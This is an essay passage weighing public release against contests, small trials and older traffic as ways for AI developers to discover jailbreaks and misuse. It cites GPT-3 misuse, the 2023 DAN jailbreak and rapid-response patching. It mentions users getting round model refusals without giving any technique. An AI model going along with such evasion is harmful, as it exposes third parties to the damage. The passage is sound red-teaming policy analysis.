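The best argument for learning by release is that developers guess wrongly about what people will do. OpenAI prepared for customers who would use GPT-3 to spread political disinformation. It also found people using the model to promote dubious medical products and act out racist fantasies, which it had planned for much less. Testers hired to look for disinformation would presumably have missed these uses. OpenAI had also limited the length of the model's output to make propaganda harder to write, but in a trial the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules.

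OpenAI claimed that it couldn't have gained these insights without real-world deployment. The claim suited the company, which made money from deployment, but the examples it gave are specific and unflattering.

The timing also supports this argument. Peng and colleagues point out that fast repair works best when attackers first use a jailbreak for something minor, such as making a model swear, because the developer can then fix it before someone tries it on a dangerous request. That is roughly what happened in 2023, when people used DAN to get silly opinions out of a model that couldn't do much harm. Developers learned how easily users could get around refusals, two years before they judged that a model needed protection against helping with biological weapons.

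The argument against release is that developers can now get most of these benefits in other ways. They can hire a crowd, as Gray Swan did for its month-long contest in 2025. They can start with a small group of users, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, and read the complaints. They need real traffic to measure false refusals, but it can come from a model already in use instead of the one they are worried about, as it did when Anthropic measured its 2026 classifiers. Only releasing the most capable model shows how people use its newest abilities, and misuse of those abilities would do the most harm.

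When a developer learns about jailbreaks only after release, the harm falls largely on people who didn't agree to the test. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may not be enough where a single harmful output can do great damage. If a developer learns about a jailbreak from a successful attack on a hospital, it is too late to prevent that attack. By 2026 Anthropic aimed to ensure that it and its partners found major jailbreaks before malicious people could use them.

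The case for releasing models like those of 2023 was good, but it is much weaker for a model that can do what only a few experts can. The developer of such a model should have to explain what it expects to learn from release that a contest, a small trial or older traffic wouldn't show.

Even this judgement rests on a record biased in favour of release. Some public discoveries look newer than they are because developers didn't publish earlier internal findings, which makes release seem more informative than it was. Criminals who succeed with a jailbreak also have little reason to publicise it. If nobody notices the harm, it is missing from the record, and release seems less harmful than it was.

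Other gaps in the record can make public jailbreaks seem less useful than they were. When a public jailbreak leads to a fix, nobody can count the attacks that the fix prevented. A company also has a reason to say it already knew about a flaw, even if it didn't. Before each launch, a developer could give an outside body a dated list of the attacks it knows about, to compare later with what users find. With such a list, outsiders could have checked what OpenAI's staff said they had known before ChatGPT's release.
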